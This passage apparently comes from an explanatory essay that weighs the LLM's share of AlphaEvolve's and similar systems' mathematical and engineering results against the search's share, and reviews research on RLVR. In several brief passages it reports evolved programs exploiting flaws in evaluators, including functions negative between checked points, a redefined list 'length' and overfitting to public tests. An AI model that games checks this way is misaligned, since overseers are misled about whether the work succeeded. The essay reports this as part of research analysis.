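The models improved a program that searches for these weights, rather than proposing the weights directly. They started from a standard program that uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights in the direction that reduces the error. In the example that Novikov and colleagues published, the models made 15 successive edits. The changes included random noise to help the search escape dead ends and a penalty that pulled the weights towards whole and half numbers. The evaluator ran each version from several random starts and rounded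 the weights so that any solution would be exact. It then scored each version on the fewest multiplications that version achieved and how often it achieved them.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that the team tested 54 matrix sizes. AlphaEvolve matched the best known count for 38 of them and improved on it for 14.

Older methods, however, already multiplied 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications or fewer. *Matrix multiplication update* (2022) had described one by Shmuel Winograd that uses 48, and *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* adds that Abraham Waksman got down to 46 in 1970. Winograd's method uses the identity

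x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂,

where the x's come from a row of the first matrix and the y's from a column of the second. The right-hand side has three multiplications instead of two, but the program can compute x₁x₂ once for the whole row and y₁y₂ once for the whole column. For 4×4 matrices that makes 32 + 8 + 8 = 48.

The identity works only if the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Multiplying out the brackets gives y₂x₂ where the left-hand side has x₂y₂. These are equal for numbers but usually not for matrices, so the method fails when the entries are blocks.

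This matters because the savings add up in large matrices. A program can split a large matrix into a 4×4 grid of blocks, split each block in the same way, and continue until only single numbers remain. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, that takes six levels. Using 48 multiplications instead of 49 at every level saves 12% of the multiplications, because (48/49)⁶ is about 0.88, and the saving grows with the size of the matrix. Waksman's method can help only at the last level, where the blocks have become numbers. Combined with Strassen's method at the other levels, it saves 6% however large the matrix is.

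| Method | Multiplications for 4×4 | Works at every level? |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 64 | yes |
| Strassen, used twice | 49 | yes |
| Winograd | 48 | no |
| Waksman | 46 | no |
| AlphaTensor (an earlier DeepMind system) | 47 | yes, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0 |
| AlphaEvolve | 48 | yes, for complex numbers |

AlphaEvolve set a record for recursive algorithms over the complex numbers, but it did not find the smallest number of multiplications for 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge the older methods in a footnote, but many people who repeated the claim left it out.

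Davis also objected that one multiplication of complex numbers takes three multiplications of real numbers, so the new algorithm could need anywhere from 50 to 144 for real matrices. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* notes that later work removed this problem with a version that uses only rational numbers, and lists reaching 47 multiplications as an unsolved problem.

Davis was also right that the result does little for the theory of very large matrices. Applied recursively to n-by-n matrices, the new algorithm needs a number of operations that grows as n^2.792, compared with n^2.807 for Strassen's. Mathematicians already had algorithms whose operation counts grow as about n^2.37, though these are too unwieldy to use.

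### Gains inside Google

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems. One task was to decide which machine in a data centre should take each new job. A bad choice can leave a machine with free processors but no memory, so that nothing else fits on it. Let c be the share of a machine's free processing capacity that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The rule that AlphaEvolve found gives the machine the score

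−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the scheduler prefers the highest score. The last two terms add up to at least 2, and to exactly 2 when c = m, so the rule favours machines where the job would use up both resources evenly. If it would take 10% of each, the score is −2.2. If it would take 10% of the processing capacity and 50% of the memory, the score is −5.8.

Novikov and colleagues tested the rule on recent workloads that had not been used in the search, and Google then deployed it across all its data centres. The rule is a few lines long and recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

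AlphaEvolve also found better ways to divide up the large matrix multiplications used in training Gemini. These calculations ran 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The search took days, while engineers would normally have spent months on this work. In another test, AlphaEvolve achieved a 32% speedup of a key operation in a model that was already in use.

The chip result was more modest. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and the company included the change in an upcoming design, but Google's other software had independently found the same improvement.

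Gemini models thus helped shorten the training of later Gemini models. The AlphaEvolve paper calls the gains moderate and says each round of this feedback takes months. A 1% saving in training time is useful but tiny compared with the yearly growth in computing power that laboratories have relied on.

### Sixty-seven problems and the failures among them

Davis complained that DeepMind had named only the problems on which AlphaEvolve broke records. In November 2025, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gave a fuller account, covering 67 problems and including the failures. The team included Terence Tao, a leading mathematician. The problems, in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, ranged from packing shapes to moving a sofa round a corner. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them, improved on several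 and fell short on others. Preparing a problem usually took a few hours at most.

The team used AlphaEvolve in two modes. In search mode, the evolved program looks for one good object of a fixed size, such as a packing of 11 shapes. The object may be excellent, but the program that found it is often hard to learn from. In generaliser mode, the program must construct a good object for any size n, and the evaluator scores the program on many values of n. This is harder, but a program that succeeds may contain a general formula.

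Generaliser mode produced new Kakeya sets. In this version of the problem, the coordinates of each point are whole numbers modulo a prime p, and the goal is to find the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points, for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The previous bound had the same first two terms but a less precise final term. Two other Google systems then produced a formal proof. Deep Think, a reasoning system, wrote the proof, and AlphaProof translated it into Lean.

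In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. The construction was very close to one already in the literature. The team had not given AlphaEvolve that paper, but it could have been in the Gemini models' training data, so the result is weak evidence that the system found the construction independently.

In one of the failures, AlphaEvolve's models were able to write better programs but did so only after a one-sentence hint. The team asked for small Nikodym sets, which are closely related to Kakeya sets, in a plane with q² points. The best known sets leave out about q^(3/2) of the points. AlphaEvolve's first sets left out only about q log q, which is far fewer when q is large. The team then ran the experiment again and told the system that q^(3/2) was possible, without explaining how. It immediately found sets that left out a constant fraction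 of that number, and it eventually matched the known result.

In higher dimensions, AlphaEvolve produced a complicated Nikodym construction that Deep Think could not easily analyse. The mathematicians simplified it, found a better one by hand, and improved on the best known bound. Tao wrote a separate paper about the result.

The choice of model mattered less on easy problems than on hard ones. Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong model with one that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. On one problem about functions, the cheap model needed roughly twice as many calls to beat the published record but still cost less, at a few dollars in total. On the harder Nikodym problem, it never reached the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in a cheap one, perhaps because the cheap model's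 weaker suggestions added variety.

Overall, the team thought AlphaEvolve was good at finding constructions within reach of current mathematics that nobody had taken the time to find. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights.

### Later uses

Searching for constructions can also help prove that something is impossible. Georgiev and colleagues note that Nagda and others applied AlphaEvolve to complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. The AlphaEvolve results, from September 2025, concern problems such as finding a short round trip through many cities, where even a nearly optimal answer can be hard to compute. Proofs of such hardness often depend on a small finite structure that translates one problem into another. A program can check such a structure, so AlphaEvolve can search for one. People supply the argument that turns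 it into a general theorem.

By 2026, people outside Google could also use the method. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* describes a version for outside users, who must supply working code and a way to measure its performance. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

The most prominent mathematical use of AlphaEvolve in 2026 was again in matrix multiplication. The exponent ω is the smallest for which the work of multiplying two n×n matrices grows roughly as n^ω. For decades, mathematicians had lowered the upper bound on ω by refining one family of methods, which turns the question into a huge optimisation problem where any valid solution proves a bound. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, designed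 a new optimiser that handled about 7 million variables and lowered the record of 2.371339 by about 0.000097. They then had AlphaEvolve rewrite the optimiser, running each version for about five hours on one chip. This lowered the bound to 2.371177, a total improvement of 0.000162, of which AlphaEvolve contributed about 40%.

The record lasted about two months. On 6 October, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) reached 2.37115924 with a different optimiser and only about 213,000 variables.

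The same month, OpenAI released a proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of OpenAI's AI-generated mathematics, describes a 13-page argument that does not construct an algorithm. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) then gave an explicit algorithm with the same bound. OpenAI's proof starts from identities for multiplying polynomials instead of the starting point earlier record-holders had been refining. The proof lowered the bound about 750 times as much as Dupont and colleagues had.

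Dupont's team had predicted that any larger improvement would probably need new mathematical ideas. Their evaluator could score only solutions to one optimisation problem, so searching with it could not have led to OpenAI's proof. That limit came from how they set up the search, and is little evidence of what the models inside AlphaEvolve could do with a different task.

### Capacity that a single prompt does not show

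FunSearch and AlphaEvolve don't change their models' weights during a search, although some later systems train the model as they go. The models were therefore already capable of whatever they contributed to these records before the search began. This is the strongest argument from evolutionary search against judging an LLM by its first answer.

Suppose a record takes 15 successive improvements, as in the published matrix example, and the model proposes the right next step once in 100 tries. The chance of getting all 15 right in one attempt is one in 10^30. If an evaluator detects each improvement and the system saves it, each step takes 100 tries on average and all 15 take 1,500. The one-in-100 figure is made up, but the total is in line with the thousands of samples that AlphaEvolve needs.

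The calculation assumes that each step raises the score. If the first 14 improvements don't change the score, the search can't select for them and has to guess. Romera-Paredes and colleagues said that proving theorems was outside FunSearch's scope because there is no useful measure of how close a failed proof came to succeeding. Georgiev and colleagues had a milder form of the problem when they looked for arrangements of cylinders that all touch one another. Counting the cylinders that touch scores a near miss no higher than a wide gap. When they scored the distances between cylinders instead, the search was faster and more successful.

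The evaluator also has to be hard to exploit. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited flaws in their scoring. In some problems, for example, a function has to be positive everywhere, but the evaluator can test it only at a limited number of points, so a function that is negative between those points can still pass. With repeated sampling, such a flaw lets through an occasional wrong answer. Evolution makes the problem worse, because a program that exploits the flaw scores highly, becomes a parent, and passes the exploit on to its descendants. Dupont and colleagues guarded against numerical errors by recalculating their final bound with exact fractions before claiming the record.

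People have to build these evaluators, which can take much longer than the few hours Georgiev's team usually spent on a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Davis objected to a *Nature* headline that called the system "general-purpose", because even within mathematics it can work only on a narrow range of problems. These systems therefore provide strong evidence of untapped capacity where a program can measure progress, but much less for tasks such as writing a good history book or managing a team.

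## How much of the gain comes from the model and how much from the search

A sceptic can accept all of AlphaEvolve's records and still deny that they are evidence about LLMs. Programmers have evolved programs for decades by making random changes, scoring the results and building on the best ones. If AlphaEvolve is the same method with an LLM supplying the changes, the search and the evaluator may account for most of the gain.

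*The boring truth about AlphaEvolve* makes this case from the perspective of evolutionary computing. AlphaEvolve closely resembles genetic improvement, an older method that evolves patches for existing programs. The essay suggests that such systems will probably still need some traditional random mutation to go much further.

The same issue came up in the comments under *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 dialogue between Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, two researchers who disagree about how soon human-level AI will arrive. A reader was surprised that neither had mentioned AlphaEvolve, because its solutions were new and the dispute seemed to depend on whether LLMs can produce anything new. Benson-Tilsen asked whether the system would have worked without the LLM. The reader thought the question was whether people could have found the same solutions, and said they probably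 could, so Benson-Tilsen's question went unanswered.

Benson-Tilsen then asked whether any of the improvements came from something other than "chewing through bits of algebraicness", which seems to mean working mechanically through a well-defined space. The reader didn't think so, and Benson-Tilsen concluded that the example had little bearing on general intelligence. Inventing concepts that mathematicians then use would be a much stronger sign. Demski, who expects faster progress, also found AlphaEvolve unsurprising. He granted that LLMs can focus a search on better candidates but was unsure how far that could go.

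### Taking out the language model

The FunSearch team had already tested in 2023 whether the search would work without the LLM. They replaced the model with standard genetic programming, which changes code at random, and carefully tuned the random changes. This method worked better than they expected but not nearly as well as the LLM.

*EvoMO-SR* (2026) describes a similar test in symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of measurements. In the full system, an LLM refines the current formula while trying to keep its useful terms. When the researchers replaced this step with a classical mutation, which swaps a random part of the formula for another random part, accuracy fell on both datasets they tried, though they did only five runs.

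The advantage is smaller on some problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) compares LLMs with a simple evolutionary algorithm that improves protein sequences by changing one position at a time. Both started from the same populations. The LLMs' gains were limited or mixed on two well-known protein tasks, and the study concludes that LLMs are most useful where the search is harder. If single changes already lead steadily to better proteins, an LLM's informed guesses may not help much more than random changes.

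An LLM also makes it easier to move the same search to a new problem. Davis contrasted AlphaEvolve with AlphaTensor, which had no LLM and could not be extended by DeepMind beyond matrix multiplication. He thought the range of AlphaEvolve's results clearly answered the worry that FunSearch might work only on the four problems in its announcement. With classical methods, someone usually has to design mutations for each kind of problem, whereas an LLM can already edit a packing program or a scheduling rule.

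### Keeping the search and changing the model

*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks, including finding a short round trip through 60 cities, fitting equations and writing bin-packing rules. On each task, every model started from the same population of solutions and was called 300 times per run, but the models' final results differed widely.

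A model's ability without evolution, measured as the best of 12 attempts, predicted only part of the difference in final results. Gemini 1.5 Pro and the much smaller Mistral 7B started about equally good at the 60-city problem. Gemini then improved steadily, while Mistral kept producing unusual routes that were no shorter. The rate at which a run set new best scores explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as the model's initial ability. Some of that is true almost by definition, since a run that keeps setting new bests will usually finish higher.

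Models that proposed more unusual solutions did no better overall. More variety should have helped if variety were all an LLM contributed. The successful models made frequent small improvements to solutions that were already good, which takes some judgement about what to change. All 15 models are old by 2026 standards, so the size of the gaps may have changed.

Better models don't help every search. According to a comparison in the AlphaEvolve paper, which Georgiev and colleagues reproduce, FunSearch didn't benefit from larger models, but AlphaEvolve benefited from the best available ones. FunSearch's prompts contained little besides earlier functions, so a larger model's additional knowledge may have been of little use.

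A well-designed search can also make up for a weaker model. *LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) sent about 90% of requests to a small open model for local edits and used Gemini 3 Flash to look for different kinds of solution. A version of MAP-Elites kept near-copies from crowding out the alternatives. LEVI got the best score on six of seven computing problems, such as scheduling database transactions. It cost $4.50 per problem, except for one that cost $12.50, while the earlier systems' published runs used GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro and cost $15 to $30 per problem. The comparison is with other researchers' best reported results, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the search design, but it is evidence against the idea that only the strongest model matters.

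### Keeping the model and simplifying the search

The AlphaEvolve team removed five parts of their system, one at a time. They tested each removal on finding matrix multiplication algorithms, and also tested two of the removals on the kissing number problem.

| Part removed | What the system did instead |
|---|---|
| Evolution | Gave the model the same starting program every time |
| Context in the prompt | Gave the model no added information about the problem |
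| Strong models | Used a single small model |
| Whole-file editing | Evolved only the function that measures the error |
| Evolving instructions | Stopped using the LLM to improve its own prompts |

Every removal made the average result over three runs significantly worse. The version without evolution, which was a form of repeated sampling with the LLM and the evaluator, did worse than the full system on both tasks. None of the tests removed the LLM altogether.

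*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) found much less benefit from evolution. It compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Random sampling gives the model the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, adds a random selection of those that ran successfully to the prompt for the next batch, and repeats this a few times. Neither method uses scores to decide what goes in the prompt. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem.

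| Problem (better direction) | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős overlap (lower) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
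| Sums and differences (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Distance ratio (lower) | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing (higher) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four, probably with a much smaller budget. The models' training data ended in January 2025, before DeepMind published AlphaEvolve's results, so they could not have memorised the answers.

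ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so luck may have affected some results. It also split its calls between strong and cheap Gemini models, while the simple methods used only the strongest, so the methods had the same budget but not the same mix of models. On these problems, spending the money on better model calls worked about as well as spending it on an elaborate search.

Both simple methods also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems when each method could write 50 programs. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, an evolutionary system built for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions. Random sampling matched or beat it in only two, so seeing earlier attempts helped there.

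The kissing number is the clearest exception. The simple methods reached 438 spheres, far below the 592 that mathematicians already had, and ShinkaEvolve did worse. AlphaEvolve's 593 may have depended on its larger budget and better human advice as well as on evolution, but evolution did help on this problem in AlphaEvolve's own tests.

A weaker model may need more help from the search. *CodeEvolve* reports that, with an open model of 30 billion parameters, only the full evolutionary system beat AlphaEvolve at packing 32 circles in a square. For 26 circles, a simpler version of evolution needed more than twice as many evaluations to match it.

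*DeltaEvolve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Gideoni's results. It replaced AlphaEvolve's usual choice of the best earlier programs with a random choice, and performance collapsed even though the prompt still contained the scores. Sequential sampling also chooses at random, but only from the previous batch, so it may avoid filling the prompt with old failures.

### What changes during a run

Final scores don't show how a system reached them. For *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs by four evolutionary systems, using five models on 16 tasks, six from mathematics and ten from programming contests. They call the collection EvoTrace and built a tool, EvoReplay, to rerun parts of it under altered conditions. Each run had 100 iterations, far fewer than AlphaEvolve typically uses.

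They sorted edits into nine types:

- tuning constants
- refining an existing routine
- replacing a core part of the algorithm (an "architectural change")
- adding a component
- making the same calculation faster
- fixing a bug
- removing code
- reorganising code without changing what it does
- adding or dropping an outside software library

An LLM assigned the labels, often more than one per edit. A researcher labelled 200 edits without seeing the LLM's answers, and the two sets of labels matched exactly for 74.5% of those edits.

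Tuning constants was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to raise the score. Architectural changes had an odds ratio of 1.55, so if other edits succeeded 20% of the time, architectural changes would succeed about 28% of the time. The ratio was 1.61 for making a calculation faster and 3.58 for changing an outside library. The last figure is shaky because it comes from only 104 edits and covers the one type for which the LLM's labels failed the human check. Tuning still had some value, since it was about 1.3 times as common among edits that set a new best score as among all edits.

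The systems also repeated themselves. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually about five iterations before. The share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Some of this repetition may be harmless, but it suggests the systems don't keep good track of what they have already tried.

Pelleriti and colleagues then tuned only the constants in programs taken from the middle of mathematical runs. They used Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that chooses each new setting based on earlier results, and allowed 24 evaluations per program. This improved 22 of 36 programs. They compared the tuned score with the best score of the whole run in 15 cases, and it was at least as good in 13 of them. In one geometry problem, evolution finished at 0.521, while tuning an intermediate program reached 0.886.

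In these runs, the later iterations mostly did work that an ordinary optimiser could have done with less compute. That supports part of the sceptic's objection. But the optimiser could only adjust a program that an LLM had written and could not replace its algorithm.

In another test, Pelleriti and colleagues checked whether breakthroughs were luck. They took 36 moments when a run had set a new best and, for each one, gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The new programs almost always ran and were almost never identical to the original. Their median score was 76% of the original's. Pelleriti and colleagues read this as a sign that the gains are broadly reproducible, but the 76% is a share of the total score, not of the improvement. If the previous best had already scored 90% of the new one, a program that scores 76% has reproduced none of the breakthrough.

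Some gains disappeared when the researchers rescored the contest programs on the organisers' private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private rating fell by 1,610 points. OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the same problem.

Random noise in the evaluator can be just as misleading. Gideoni and colleagues used several systems to design ways of combining LLM calls to answer competition mathematics questions. The designs scored well during the search partly because the search had selected lucky results. On new questions, they all did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer.

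### What people contribute

In June 2025, Davis asked DeepMind to publish how much human time and computing AlphaEvolve's results had taken, and how many attempts with different settings. The system has many options, and he pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell how well it would work without an expert adjusting them. DeepMind has since provided part of the answer in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, which describes 11 outside mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and set up more than 2,300 experiments, or about 210 each. They typically began with short trials and changed the set-up before committing to runs of several days.

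Much of this work went into the evaluator. One mathematician wanted to cut every edge of a geometric figure with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts in higher dimensions) as possible. The score was a whole number, so it did not show near misses, which had also been the problem with counting touching cylinders. The DeepMind team suggested allowing incomplete solutions with a heavy penalty for every missed edge, so that the search could move through them towards a complete one. Other users had to close loopholes, such as one where AlphaEvolve created a new kind of list and changed what its "length" meant.

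Expertise in the subject also helped. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always performed much better when a specialist in the problem used it, and that insightful advice almost always improved its results significantly. Gideoni and colleagues ran a small test of this on circle packing, in which ShinkaEvolve reached the best published result in three of three runs with an expert's hints and one of three without them. Three runs each are too few to rule out luck, but the result fits what Georgiev's team saw over many problems.

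A better formulation can matter even more. For the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions more easily. ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods then reached 0.3482, still for $20. This improvement, which came from people reformulating the problem, is about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

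LLMs are also starting to do some of the set-up. In the DeepMind study, an assistant turned a short description into a problem statement, a starting program and an evaluator, and another LLM-based tool looked for loopholes. One participant said they would have made no progress if they'd had to write the code themselves. But the drafts often needed correction, and the mathematicians still chose the problems and decided which results to pursue.

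### Dividing the credit

Dividing the credit between the model and the search by percentage doesn't make much sense. Suppose each alone could solve 10 problems out of 100, and together they solve 90. Removing either one loses 80, so 80 of the 90 could be credited to each. The experiments are more useful for showing which parts can be replaced. A simpler method can often replace the evolutionary algorithm, but replacing the LLM with random mutation has usually made the results much worse. All of the methods need the evaluator.

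When random sampling does as well as evolution, the model has written the winning program in a single attempt from the original prompt. This is more direct evidence of untapped capacity in the LLM than a result that took hundreds of rounds of selection. It also limits the earlier argument that finding 15 improvements at once, each with a 1% chance, would take about 10^30 attempts. That estimate assumes the chances are independent, and on several of these problems they apparently aren't.

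The same finding makes some of the discoveries less impressive. When four different systems all reach 0.3521, that value is probably close to the best the formulation allows, and a competent programmer might have reached it with standard tools. Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that experts could probably have matched some of their improvements with traditional methods. For records like these, Benson-Tilsen seems about right that the model supplied good programming and knowledge of standard techniques, while the computer worked through the possibilities. The results are still new, so they count against claim A (that LLMs cannot produce anything new), but a small numerical improvement is weak evidence that a system can form new concepts.

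The general constructions are harder to explain this way. AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional Kakeya construction is a formula that works for infinitely many primes, which tuning constants for one case doesn't normally produce. But the construction only improved the last term of a known bound.

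## Training on answers that can be checked

AlphaEvolve's search doesn't change its models' weights, so the models are no better at matrix multiplication afterward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same kind of evaluator to update a model's weights.

If RLVR gives models new abilities, it could keep improving them for as long as people can supply harder problems. If it only makes models do reliably what they could already do occasionally, the gains will run out once they do all of those things reliably, which would make Claim B, that the present recipe is about to stop improving, more plausible.

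### One training step

Most published experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close relative. For each problem, the training program does the following:

1. It samples a group of answers from the current model, often 8 or 16.
2. It gives each answer a reward r, usually 1 if the evaluator accepts the final answer and 0 if not.
3. It calculates each answer's advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.
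4. It adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to A.

Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be 2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so useful and useless steps in the same correct answer get equal credit.

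If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a problem contributes nothing to the update. This matters most for the hardest problems. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries will fail all eight attempts 99.2% of the time, so only about one group in 125 would contribute to the update.

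*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four training methods, two of which give credit for individual steps, on a path-finding task that the base model never solved. The model learned nothing with any of them, but all four methods succeeded on an easier version that the base model solved about 20% of the time.

The dead end comes partly from subtracting the group's mean reward, which leaves no training signal when every answer fails. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give wrong answers a reward of −1 and don't subtract the mean. A group of eight failures then makes all eight wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for answers the model hasn't tried.

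### Why the curves cross

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that RLVR adds no new ability. The paper compares models before and after RLVR, using Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of mathematics problems, and other models on programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version did with 128 attempts per problem.

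On any single problem, the model with the higher pass@1 also has the higher pass@k. The curves can cross only if training helps on some problems and hurts on others. Here is a made-up test with two problems:

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 49% | 96% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

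The trained model is more than four times as good at a single attempt, but the base model leads from k = 11 onwards.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base model solved, at least once, nearly all the competition problems that the trained model ever solved. To rule out lucky guesses, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems in a school-level set. The base model had at least one sound argument for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. They concluded that RLVR makes a model better at sampling solutions it could already produce, without adding new kinds of reasoning. Distillation, in which a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one, did raise pass@k at every k they tried.

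Even if that is all RLVR does, it is very useful. If training raises a model's success rate from one in 1,000 to one in ten, and an evaluator lets through 1% of wrong answers, then at most 92% of the answers that pass will be right, up from 9% before training. Without an evaluator, the user has to rely on a single answer, which will be right one time in ten instead of one in 1,000.

But the loss on problem B also matters. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* points out that search and repeated attempts help most on problems a model rarely solves. Training that eliminates those rare successes can make the model less useful for search, even as its benchmark scores rise.

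### Longer training and harder problems

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study, ProRL, which reported that prolonged training widened the range of problems a model could solve, mostly where the base model had solved few.

Their own experiments showed that the crossing is common in RLVR but not inevitable. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, especially on mathematics tests, pass@1 rose while pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark.

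Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies the two models used on 240 questions, taking 16 answers per question from each model. The trained model used fewer strategies per question (2.66 on average, compared with 3.24 for the base model), but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which is much faster. These strategies may not be new abilities, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that training can widen coverage simply by making rare strategies common.

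Chen and colleagues explain why standard training tends to make models lose the ability to solve some problems. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is probably already close to 100%. Further training on the problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it keeps concentrating probability on a few favoured solutions. In their main experiment, the share of training spent on problems the model solved at least seven times in eight grew from 16% to 64%. On two hard benchmarks, the last three quarters of training raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

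During the same training, the model gained the ability to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Some of these gains may be luck, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing it 256 times in a row. A version trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts provides better evidence, because its pass@256 was higher than the base model's on the difficult benchmarks.

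A gentler method that gave most weight to those problems matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on three of four benchmarks. On the fourth, AIME 2025, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. The method therefore prevented nearly all of the loss in these tests but added fairly little.

Lucky guesses could still distort these comparisons. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Wen and others, who found that checking the reasoning as well as the answer can change which model covers more problems. Yue and colleagues checked too few problems by hand to settle this, but they found the same crossing in programming, where a guess almost never passes the tests used to check answers.

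### Abilities the base model did not show

The clearest evidence that RLVR can add new abilities comes from tasks where the base model scores zero. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model failed every sampled attempt at a family of programming puzzles. The researchers first rewarded it for the share of tests each program passed. Its success rate on full solutions stayed below 1% for a while, but that was enough for ordinary pass-or-fail rewards to work. Performance then jumped, and the model ended up solving nearly all the puzzles.

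This kind of training is limited in what it can build. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model had to chain simple operations it already knew. When earlier training had included chains of two, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without those examples, the model made no progress. According to the paper, another group had succeeded without such examples in a different setting.

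*Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 69%, compared with 40% after ordinary RLVR. The improvement extended to longer chains than those used in training, but the test measured only average accuracy, so the base model might have solved such chains occasionally.

Cai and colleagues used a stronger model to get past the zero-reward barrier. In each of three rounds, they gave the model they were training the stronger model's worked solutions to 20 problems at or beyond its limit, and then continued with RLVR. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models', while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone, because the training also included worked solutions, though only a few dozen.

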